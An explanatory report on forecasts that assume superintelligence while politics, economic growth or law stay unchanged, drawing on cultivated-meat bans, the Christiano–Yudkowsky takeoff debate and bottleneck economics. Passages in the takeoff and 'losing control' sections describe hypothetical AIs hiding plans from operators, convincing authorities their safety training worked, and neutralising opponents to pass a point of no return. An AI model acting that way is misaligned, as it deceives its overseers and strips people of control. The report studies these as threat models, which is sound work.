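# Scenarios in which superintelligence arrives and the rest of the world stays the same

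## What it means to assume superintelligence in an unchanged world

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built one yet, but forecasters, economists and campaigners already plan around its arrival, and many of their plans assume that most other things will stay the same. For example, the economy keeps growing by a few per cent a year, or legislatures keep answering to the same lobbies. In this report, an unchanged-world scenario is one that assumes superintelligence, or something close to it, while keeping some large part of the world as it is now.

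A fairly clear example comes from people who want to end factory farming. Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors, without slaughter, but so far they sell tiny amounts at very high prices. In *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Lewis Bollard, who led the farm animal welfare programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, whether his job was just to make conditions more tolerable until artificial general intelligence (AGI) solved the problem. Bollard thought not. He expected AGI to bring better alternative proteins, but most people want real meat, seven US states had already banned cultivated meat, and the European Union might follow. Even if AGI solved the scientific problems, companies might not be able to sell the result.

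By May 2026, eight states had restricted the sale or manufacture of cell-cultured protein, five of them permanently (Oklahoma Farm Report, *Alternative Proteins*, 2026). Florida was the first, in 2024, and in March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend its law (National Agricultural Law Center, *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*). Federal regulators had already approved the product. *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi, 2026) attributes the state bans largely to economic protectionism, with some underlying cultural anxiety.

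Bollard's answer, then, is hard to fault as an account of the 2020s, but it combines the politics of one year with a machine from some unknown later year, which might do the work of every food scientist, lobbyist and legislative aide in the country. The farm lobby may keep its present influence in that world, but someone has to explain why. *The Future Is Weird*, a blog post about conversations in San Francisco's AI companies, makes the more general complaint that people there often treat humanity as constant and technology as the only thing that changes.

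### Terms

How odd the cultivated-meat claim sounds depends a lot on what "AGI" means, and people use the term for very different systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale, which runs from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, with a separate axis for generality. An AI at the "competent" level might not affect farm politics for decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the term "AGI" as too vague to be very useful and refers instead to superintelligence or specific dangerous capabilities.

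Strong AGI is a narrower idea. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, defines it as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply. The essay sets out what two camps agree on, though they disagree about nearly everything after 2030. One camp produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The other is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

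Even human-level AI would be a strange thing to have around, because software can be copied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three yearly trends: hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms get about 3 times more efficient. Together they increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of an AI than there are people for each instance running today. The paper calls each of the three factors uncertain, and the trends may well not last.

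Genewein and colleagues picture superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests imagining, at a minimum, a crowd of AGIs that are each well above the top human expert, think at a hundred times human speed and coordinate superbly. Dealing with such a system would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. It would still not be omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can be certain that it would, for example, cure ageing or build Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to collect its energy), so a scenario that assumes superintelligence need not assume such achievements.

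Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level impact, or large but subhuman impact, to superintelligence. Writers choose different starting points, so two people can expect the same events but disagree about how long takeoff lasts.

The last two terms, capability and diffusion, matter most to anyone who expects a familiar future. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and governments, including the changes in work and rules that its use requires. Cultivated meat shows the gap between them. Cells may behave differently when a company moves them from a small tank to a large one. AI-driven models known as digital twins could predict what will happen at each increase in size, but few firms use them. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a study for the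 research group Rethink Priorities, found AI adoption across the industry far below what the tools would allow. The industry has a small workforce and little money. Its firms also have little data and keep it secret, and a firm without data can't benefit from a more capable model.

A world with strong AGI would not necessarily have the same gap, though. Today's tools depend on people to collect the data, whereas a strong AGI could plan and direct the missing experiments itself. Some causes of slow diffusion come from the limits of current AI and would disappear with them. Others, such as the time it takes to pour concrete or pass a law, may remain.

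### What the scenarios hold fixed

"The world stays the same" can mean at least four things, and an argument against one may not refute the others. The classification below is this report's own and includes a real example of each.

- The world up to the day superintelligence arrives. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* agree in the Asterisk essay that AI will be, broadly speaking, a normal technology until strong AGI, though a footnote adds that the normality may end somewhat earlier.
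- Economic growth afterwards. In a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, economists who had to assume rapid AI progress still forecast growth of only a few per cent a year.
- Property, law and work afterwards. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's essay on capital asks how unequal a fully automated economy would become, and lets present-day property rights run on into it.
- The abilities of everyone except the leading AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this charge against *AI 2027*, where he thinks one AI grows enormously powerful while everybody else's defences stay about where they are.

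Bollard's worry belongs with property, law and work. Most scenarios hold one of these things fixed and let the others change, sometimes drastically. *AI 2027* predicts a few years of ordinary life and then possibly nanofactories. Trammell and Patel do not dispute explosive growth. So it helps to identify what an author has held fixed before deciding whether the author is being silly.

### Predictions, simplifications and modest forecasts

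When an author describes part of the world as unchanged, they are sometimes predicting that it will stay the same. Bollard makes a hedged prediction of this kind. He calls it a "significant possibility" that factory farming outlasts AGI, and says that the fate of cultivated meat depends on what happens with AGI.

In other cases the author holds something fixed to isolate one effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper arguing that AI could produce a century of technical progress in less than a decade, does this when it estimates how fast AI research effort would grow once it matched human effort. The paper assumes that every improvement goes into running more AI researchers of the same quality and none into making them smarter. Running costs fall about tenfold a year and the hardware for running models grows about 2.5 times, so the AI workforce grows about 25 times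 a year. No laboratory would use its improvements this way, and the paper doesn't claim that one would. The assumption simplifies the calculation and lowers the estimate, so the true figure is probably higher.

A study of the science of meat can reasonably simplify by assuming that today's food regulators stay in place. The assumption becomes risky when someone acts on the result. If readers decide to spend the next decade's money on lobbying those regulators because AGI will handle the science, they are relying on the regulators still being there. Assuming that politics won't change after AGI, because the changes are too hard to foresee, is as definite a guess as any other, and here it may be a worse one than most.

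Some forecasts resemble unchanged-world scenarios but aren't. Moulange and McAuliffe reviewed the obstacles to cultivated meat and concluded, much as Bollard did, that AI probably can't do much about political bans. But their summary table assumes no AGI or transformative AI within the next five years. They stopped at five years because transformative AI has a non-trivial chance of arriving over a longer period, and they list its early arrival among the ways their analysis could be wrong. Their forecast is a modest one about AI with modest abilities, and it is internally consistent. Bollard reaches nearly the same conclusion from a very different premise.

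Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than one per cent to productivity over ten years belongs here too, because it assumes that AI will profitably take over only a small share of tasks. So does the work of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years. In the Asterisk essay, they accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the decade. Recent progress gives some reason to think that they underrate AI's capabilities, but critics who accuse them of imagining superintelligence in an ordinary world have misread them.

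### What "implausible" can mean

People who attack unchanged-world scenarios call them implausible, and the word covers three complaints of very different strength.

The harshest test is for logical contradiction. When AI takes over one task today, the people who did it can usually move to another. But someone who assumes strong AGI can't consistently say that displaced workers will move to new tasks the machines can't learn, because a strong AGI by definition learns new tasks at least as well as the best humans. They could still consistently say that patients will want human nurses, or that the law will require human judges. Few published scenarios fail this test, and the cultivated-meat claim passes it because a legislature can ban a food no matter how intelligent the machine that designed it.

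More often the complaint is about probability: each half of the scenario is believable and the two together are not. Take a forecaster who gives strong AGI by 2040 an even chance. On another day she gives an even chance that farm politics in 2040 will work much as it does now. Neither forecast would raise an eyebrow. Here is one way in which both could be right, in a hundred imagined futures (the numbers are only for illustration):

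| | Farm politics much as now | Farm politics transformed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI by 2040 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| No strong AGI by 2040 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Multiplying her two forecasts, a half times a half, would give 25 futures that contain both strong AGI and familiar farm politics, but the table has 5. The multiplication is only valid if the two are unrelated, and here AGI itself is the main reason to expect a change in farm politics. We should instead ask her how likely farm politics is to stay the same given strong AGI. This is a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened, and in the table it is one in ten. A campaigner who plans for a world where AGI has perfected the meat and only the bans remain in the way is planning for that one-in-ten case, though it may still be worth some money.

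She could reasonably reply that institutions are slow to change, and that the chance of unchanged farm politics with AGI is more like eight in ten. That puts 40 futures in the top left cell. If she also keeps the 45 in the cell below, her overall forecast for unchanged farm politics has to rise from 50 per cent to 85. If she instead keeps her forecast at 50 per cent, only 10 of the 50 futures without AGI can have unchanged farm politics. That would mean politics is far more stable with strong AGI than without it, which hardly anyone believes.

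The same arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction, towards pessimism. Moulange and McAuliffe sort the obstacles to cultivated meat into five groups (science, cost, regulation and politics, consumers, funding), all of which must be overcome for it to displace ordinary meat. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being overcome after AGI, and the five are independent, the chance of overcoming them all is about 8 per cent. But the result changes if AGI transforms society in half of all futures, where each obstacle has a 95 per cent chance of being overcome, and leaves it alone in the other half, where each has a 25 per cent chance. The average for each obstacle is still 60 per cent, but the chance of overcoming all five is now about 39 per cent, because in the transformed futures they tend to be overcome together. Treating the obstacles as independent assumes that nothing will happen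 that affects them all at once, which is the point in dispute.

The third complaint is that a scenario lacks a mechanism. Even if it is coherent and nobody can estimate its probability well, its author hasn't explained why part of the world stays unchanged. For the meat bans, the usual explanation is farm lobbying, which Mortazavi's account of protectionism supports for the present. But lobbies depend on such things as jobs in a district, campaign money and legislators' reliance on people who know the industry, and strong AGI would disturb all of these. An author who expects the lobby to survive should explain what would sustain it instead. A critic who expects the bans to end should likewise explain how, since superior intelligence doesn't by itself repeal a statute. Legislators would have to vote for repeal, a court would have to strike the law down, or legislatures would have to lose power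 altogether.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why institutions might lag, using what it calls asymmetric acceleration. Technology may speed up tenfold while human thought, elections and court calendars do not. The paper compares this to living through the whole of the last century's technical change while everyone on Earth is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is a decent reason to expect old laws to stay on the books for a while, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have the same effect they have now. South Dakota's ban on selling cell-cultured protein runs from July 2026 to the end of June 2030. At ten times the usual pace, those four years would hold about forty years of new technology, and the industry that the ban's sponsors wrote it to protect could disappear before the ban expires.

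## Whether the world would change before superintelligence arrives

*AI 2027* predicts that life will look fairly ordinary until strong AGI arrives. The main argument against this is that if slightly weaker AI systems come first and people put them to work, those systems should already have changed the economy, and probably politics, before superintelligence arrives.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

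### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the standard case for an early transformation in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He observes that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and infers that someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. He also claims that the worse version would have almost as large an effect. If incredibly powerful AI could make the world economy grow by 100 per cent a year, very powerful AI might make it grow by 50 per cent.

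Christiano thinks that years, rather than months or decades, would separate superintelligence from the weaker systems before it. He also thinks people would have time to use those weaker systems, because he expects deployment to speed up as AI improves. Current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and systems between them will deploy at intermediate speeds. He therefore expects superintelligence to appear in a world where strange things are already happening and most people have noticed.

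He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth averaging about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At the present rate of about 3 per cent, world output takes about 23 years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging roughly six times the current rate.

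The term "slow takeoff" confuses people because it means that AI has a large effect sooner than in a fast takeoff. A later Astral Codex Ten post points out that on a graph comparing the two, the slow curve lies above the fast one the whole way up. Yudkowsky objects that this is true only if both curves reach superintelligence on the same date. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so the large effects they predict may also come at a later date.

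Christiano chose the ratio of four to one so that anything faster would break with historical precedent. AI Impacts, a research group, used long-run estimates of world output to check whether each doubling had come after a complete doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two exceptions, both from around the time people took up farming, when the estimates are mostly guesses about population. The historical record therefore tends to support Christiano's view, though it contains nothing much like AI.

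### Yudkowsky's sudden end

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the best record of their disagreement. Yudkowsky mainly expects that growth stays at about 5 per cent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", without a year of 30 per cent growth first.

Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligence will have predecessors, but he doesn't think a predecessor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain and haven't reached the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. A nuclear chain reaction dies out when the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows without limit when it is 1.001. AI that improves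 AI might have a similar threshold. Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would wait, while one able to hide all of them would act, so the operators might see nothing alarming until it was too late.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies select for little else, so useful abilities should appear about as early as they can. He thinks sudden leaps happen mostly in neglected fields. For example, AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expects companies to have put trillions of dollars into AI research by the time AGI is near, and it is hard to find a giant improvement that everybody else missed in a field that crowded. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier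 one could have done it in a month and would have reached superintelligence first.

Yudkowsky answers that a field can attract a lot of money without much of it going to the right part of the field. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone else who was working on ways to travel. Nobody can settle this by reasoning alone, but Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

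Yudkowsky also thinks that rules slow much of the economy, and this half of his case doesn't depend on a jump in the technology. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time waiting for permission, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save very little time. Open borders and more housing would also make the world far richer, but governments prevent both, and they would prevent AIs from building houses too. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagines that the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that everyone dies a few years before regulators would have approved it.

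Christiano finds it plausible that some countries would stay the same until superintelligence arrives, but improbable that the whole world would. He lists factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as things that AI could improve and that someone somewhere would be allowed to build. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all regulators in the developed world make the same mistakes.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong for houses and medicines but much weaker for software, which a programmer can start using the day it comes out. He more or less grants this. If he had to bet on an AI product's income suddenly jumping, he would pick a lightly regulated one such as Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. This exception is important because AI research consists largely of writing software.

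Christiano and Yudkowsky also had different pictures of a transformed world. Asked what would count as things getting crazy, Christiano named hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, a rush to expand chip manufacturing, and soaring valuations that fund more such spending. Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on the supply of houses or steel. Christiano agreed that steel production probably wouldn't rise. He imagined Google and its peers making up 10 to 20 per cent of the American economy, which need not involve very many people.

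So much of daily life could stay the same for a while in Christiano's transformed world. A cattle rancher in South Dakota might notice the change mainly in the news. Yudkowsky's ordinary world could also include a lot of AI. He said that self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions could all exist by about 2031 without contradicting his view.

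Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet, and the best candidate was whether the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before doom. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it hard to achieve, though his view didn't rule it out. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if doom came first, and then nobody would be left to pay him. Ordinary growth figures therefore can't confirm Yudkowsky's view in advance. They aren't much evidence against Christiano's view either, because he also expected a long stretch of ordinary growth first.

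### How suddenly ordinary growth can end

Suppose that an AI sector makes up 0.1 per cent of world output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. If world output starts at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI sector | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 102.9 | 103.2 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 106.0 | 106.9 | 3.6% |
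| 3 | 2.7 | 109.2 | 111.9 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 112.4 | 120.5 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 115.8 | 140.1 | 16.2% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 119.3 | 192.2 | 37.2% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 122.9 | 341.6 | 77.7% |
| 8 | 656.1 | 126.6 | 782.7 | 129.1% |

Growth stays below 5 per cent through year 3, lower than the 5.5 per cent that Christiano looked up for 2006–07. An economist who saw only these totals would think it was just a good year, but five years later the economy more than doubles in twelve months.

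This barely counts as a slow takeoff. Output more than doubles between the end of year 3 and the end of year 7, and the first one-year doubling comes in year 8. If we treat growth as continuous, the first four-year doubling finishes about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If the AI sector quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the order would reverse and the takeoff would count as fast. The sector's starting size doesn't affect the order, because a smaller sector only delays both doublings.

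Christiano originally put the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, at about 30 per cent. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 per cent, and said that almost all of that probability was now in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. A world just on the "fast" side would look much like the one in the table, so which side we end up on matters less than one might think.

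The example is crude because it adds AI's output to everyone else's and assumes the tripling continues even when AI is larger than the rest of the economy. In practice, prices fall when something becomes easy to produce, so a sector can produce far more without its share of the economy growing to match. On the other hand, AI might help the other sectors grow faster than 3 per cent. Whether anything could keep tripling at that size is a question for growth theory.

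How much the world changes before superintelligence depends on when superintelligence arrives, which the table doesn't specify. If it arrives at the end of year 3, AI makes up 2.4 per cent of the economy and most people's lives are much as before. If it arrives at the end of year 7, AI makes up 64 per cent. Christiano in effect expects it in the later years of the table, and Yudkowsky thinks it could easily come in the earlier ones.

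World output counts value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, so our place in the table depends on the AI companies' value added rather than their revenue. If a laboratory sells $50 billion of AI services and pays $35 billion of that to the owners of data centres, it has added $15 billion. The other $35 billion already appears in the accounts of the data centres and their suppliers, so adding up everybody's revenue would count it twice.

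Revenue can also understate the value of AI. Yudkowsky noted that competition may keep a laboratory's earnings well below what its product is worth to customers. A laboratory that uses its best model for its own research earns nothing from that use.

Tom Davidson's January 2023 report for Open Philanthropy cites estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the AI market at the time, or roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of world output, which was about $100 trillion. Davidson inferred that AI could then readily automate less than 1 per cent of people's cognitive work.

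### Losing control before growth picks up

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI capabilities would bring about that point after a delay, and some other set would speed up the world economy after a different delay. He sees no particular reason why the two events should come together, and he thinks the point of no return could well come first, possibly by years.

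An AI might gain dangerous influence before AI speeds up the world economy, partly because of cost. A single very clever AI that ran a political faction from behind the scenes might be worth a million dollars a day, but an AI that replaces workers throughout the economy has to be cheaper than the workers. Speeding up the economy also takes time, because firms have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI with bad aims may only need to stop people from acting against it. When Kokotajlo wrote, the people who might have acted were a small group of researchers and bloggers, and many respected people already thought them paranoid, so the AI would only have had to agree with those critics. He also considers a cold war in which the great powers keep their best AI to themselves, which prevents growth that could have happened.

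Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. As far as anyone can estimate, world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying too heavily on the analogy, but it shows that people can lose control of their future while world economic growth stays on trend.

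It gives much less support to the view that ordinary life would continue until the last day. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, but life there was not normal during those years. For life to stay normal until the end, we would need something like the quietest of Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which a flawed AI merely convinces the authorities that its safety training worked.

He also describes a case in which Christiano's test is misleading. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return passes. Because the AI is so expensive and still works under various restrictions, it speeds up the economy only gradually, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by the test, although humans lost control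 near the beginning.

One objection is that there are many more ways for an AI to be useful than ways for it to end human control, so useful AI should change the world first. Kokotajlo answers that speeding up the whole world economy might require automating something like 30 per cent of human tasks, and by then AI could easily have acquired one of the skills it would need to end human control. This seems right about world growth, but many smaller commercial successes could still come earlier. He agrees that the stock-market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than GDP, so investors might see the change coming while growth statistics showed no sign of it.

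### Research inside the laboratories

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report estimates how long the world might have between impressive AI and superintelligence. He measures takeoff by what AI could do. It starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies required.

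These milestones can pass without anyone automating anything. Roughly half of the world's $100 trillion of output goes to labour, so AI at the 20 per cent mark could add about $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable, but they might hardly be using it.

The calculation starts from a guess about difficulty. Davidson supposes that training an AI for all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20 per cent of them, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is possible. He then asks how quickly the largest training run will grow:

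- With human effort and investment alone, effective compute grows by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, it takes about eight years to grow 10,000-fold.
- AI would take over more and more of the research on chips and software as it improved, and a growing economy would pay for bigger training runs. When he simulates this feedback with his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years.
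- When he runs the simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, the median is about three years. One run in ten finishes within 0.8 years, and one in ten takes more than 12.5.

Davidson's personal range is even wider, from 0.3 to 20 years. He expects superintelligence to follow AGI in less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software at least tenfold, and the efficiency of that software already doubles about once a year.

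Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation that shows why this step could be so short. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that a doubling will be a hundred times harder by the time AGI exists, which is 4 million. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a tenth of the power that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies. If they could all work in parallel without getting in each other's way, they would finish the next doubling within about a month.

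A laboratory can use its own AI for research without persuading a hospital to buy it, retraining a sales force or waiting for a regulator. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy in general. By the time AI can do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40 per cent of the tasks in AI research. He also makes what he calls a wild guess that, with unlimited AGI but no extra machinery, the economy would grow about sixfold before running short of equipment, while research on chips would speed up a hundredfold.

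Even if AI research accelerates smoothly, as Christiano expects, it can outpace the rest of the economy. In the 2021 exchange, he imagines AI making AI research twice as fast, then doubling its pace again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year, which is less time than most companies would need to replace their payroll software.

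The Open Philanthropy model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. With a delay, how much the world changes before superintelligence depends on how long the delay is compared with takeoff. Suppose the average firm uses AI that is five years behind the best, takeoff lasts three years, and superintelligence follows a year later. Just before superintelligence, the average firm is using systems from a year before the 20 per cent mark, and economic growth may look like one of the first rows of the table. If takeoff lasts twelve years instead, the average firm is using systems from eight years after the mark, and we are in the transformed world that Christiano describes. The five-year figure is invented, and the real delay may shrink as AI gets better at installing itself.

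There are good reasons to doubt the short version. Training runs take months no matter how clever the staff are, and many experiments need more computing power than a laboratory has. Astral Codex Ten tried different settings in an online version of the model and found that the explosion disappears if extra researchers add very little, or if tasks that AI can't do delay everything else. The settings needed to prevent the explosion seem to Alexander more extreme than anything economists observe in the real economy, though he adds that nobody has ever observed an economy with 100 million disembodied researchers. The model also leaves out Yudkowsky's main worry, a new kind of AI that makes the amount of computing power irrelevant.

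Even a short takeoff would be hard to miss entirely. Davidson's model includes a "wake-up", when investors realise what AI might be worth and spending on chips starts to grow the way munitions production does in wartime. In 2023, Alexander wasn't sure whether this had already happened. So even if the world otherwise looked ordinary just before superintelligence, there would probably be an enormous construction boom.

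### Staying ordinary afterwards

The world could still be ordinary just before superintelligence arrives, and this is fairly likely if takeoff is fast. Takeoff would have to take less time than firms and governments need to absorb what AI can do. Laws could also keep the world ordinary until then. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

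A long takeoff in an otherwise unchanged world is much harder to believe. Someone would have to explain why, for ten years or so, hardly anyone used machines that could add $10 trillion a year to world output.

Most of the reasons the world might look ordinary just before superintelligence arrives stop applying once it exists. Before then, the best AI is still too weak or too new to have done much, but neither is true after a few years of superintelligence. In the worked example, suppose that total growth has to stay below 5 per cent after year 3. The AI sector, which has tripled every year until then, can grow by at most 86 per cent in year 4. By the time it makes up a fifth of world output, it can grow by only about 13 per cent a year.

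For the world to stay the same, something would have to keep the superintelligence from changing it. Energy, chips and machinery might be so hard to produce that even a superintelligence couldn't multiply them quickly. The superintelligence might also stay as expensive as Kokotajlo's AI at $10,000 an hour, though an AI that good at research would presumably work on lowering its own running costs. Or its owners might keep it out of most of the economy, but they would have to turn down a lot of money year after year, and someone would have to stop everybody else from building another one.

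The regulation Yudkowsky describes can't keep the world the same by itself after superintelligence arrives. He expects rules to hold AI back only until it is capable enough to get around them. For the rules to keep working, the superintelligence would have to obey the law, and legislators would have to keep choosing slow growth even when they could see what they were giving up.

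## Whether economic growth could stay near normal with superintelligence

Many economists who expect modest growth from AI agree that AI will become extremely capable. They argue that the tasks in an economy depend on one another, so getting much better at most of them helps only a little if the rest stay slow. A building firm with an infinitely fast architect still has to wait for its bricklayers. Economists call the slow tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

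History gives some support to the view that growth could stay near normal. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, cars, antibiotics and the internet. The managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives asks in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted that growth would stay at 2 per cent.

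### How a bottleneck limits output

Suppose that producing a certain bundle of goods takes one hour of work today. AI can do a share *a* of that work, and people do the rest. If the AI's tasks become A times faster and the people's tasks become B times faster, the same goods take a/A + (1 − a)/B hours. Output per hour is therefore:

output = 1 / (a/A + (1 − a)/B)

A and B both start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. If A then grows without limit, a/A shrinks to nothing and output approaches B/(1 − a). With B still at 1, the ceilings are:

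| Share of tasks AI performs (a) | Highest possible output | Growth a year if spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 times today's | 8.0% |
| 99% | 100 times today's | 16.6% |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The formula assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, but that people can move into the remaining tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

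World output grows by about 3 per cent a year. If the gains in the table came on top of that, an AI that became infinitely good at half of all work would raise growth to a little over 5 per cent for thirty years, which would be a long boom but hardly a transformation. If it became infinitely good at 90 per cent of work, growth would be about 11 per cent. So a forecaster who predicts near-normal growth has to assume that AI can't do roughly half of all work, or that the change is spread over a century.

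Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a harsher version of the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. If σ is 1 or more, making even one task infinitely productive makes output infinite. If σ is below 1, the unimproved tasks set a ceiling on output. In that case, when AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). With σ at one half, this gives the same ceilings as the table.

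Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the ceilings on output much lower. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so at that σ, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. They put cognitive work at roughly a third of GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 19 per cent.

These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced people idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 per cent. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would add more than that over thirty years. A superintelligence that did only desk work, and improved nothing else by doing it, might leave growth close to normal.

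### Looking for a task that superintelligence can't do

Some desk work is engineering, though, so a superintelligence would presumably design robots as part of its work. Robots that take over physical work would increase a, which raises the ceiling in the formula, B/(1 − a). Better tools for the people who do the rest would increase B, and a tenfold increase in B would raise the ceiling tenfold.

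Automating the work that remains slow would be lucrative. As AI makes other tasks cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on the slow ones. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the last tenth would go from a tenth of all spending to nearly all of it. Anyone who automated that tenth would be selling into a market several times the size of today's economy.

Growth therefore stays modest only if there is some essential task that superintelligence, with the robots it designs, can neither do nor speed up. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. This may be a fair guess about AI in general, but negotiation is a cognitive task, so a superintelligence is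 better at it by definition, and rewiring a building looks safe only until someone designs a good robot electrician. Professional sport may well stay human, but a shortage of athletes wouldn't stop the economy from growing.

Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on expensive or slow experiments. Slow experiments limit how quickly people can invent things, but economies can also grow by building more of what already exists. Several East Asian economies grew by around 10 per cent a year for long stretches, mostly by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed. Once general-purpose robots existed, the whole world could grow in a similar way without any further discoveries.

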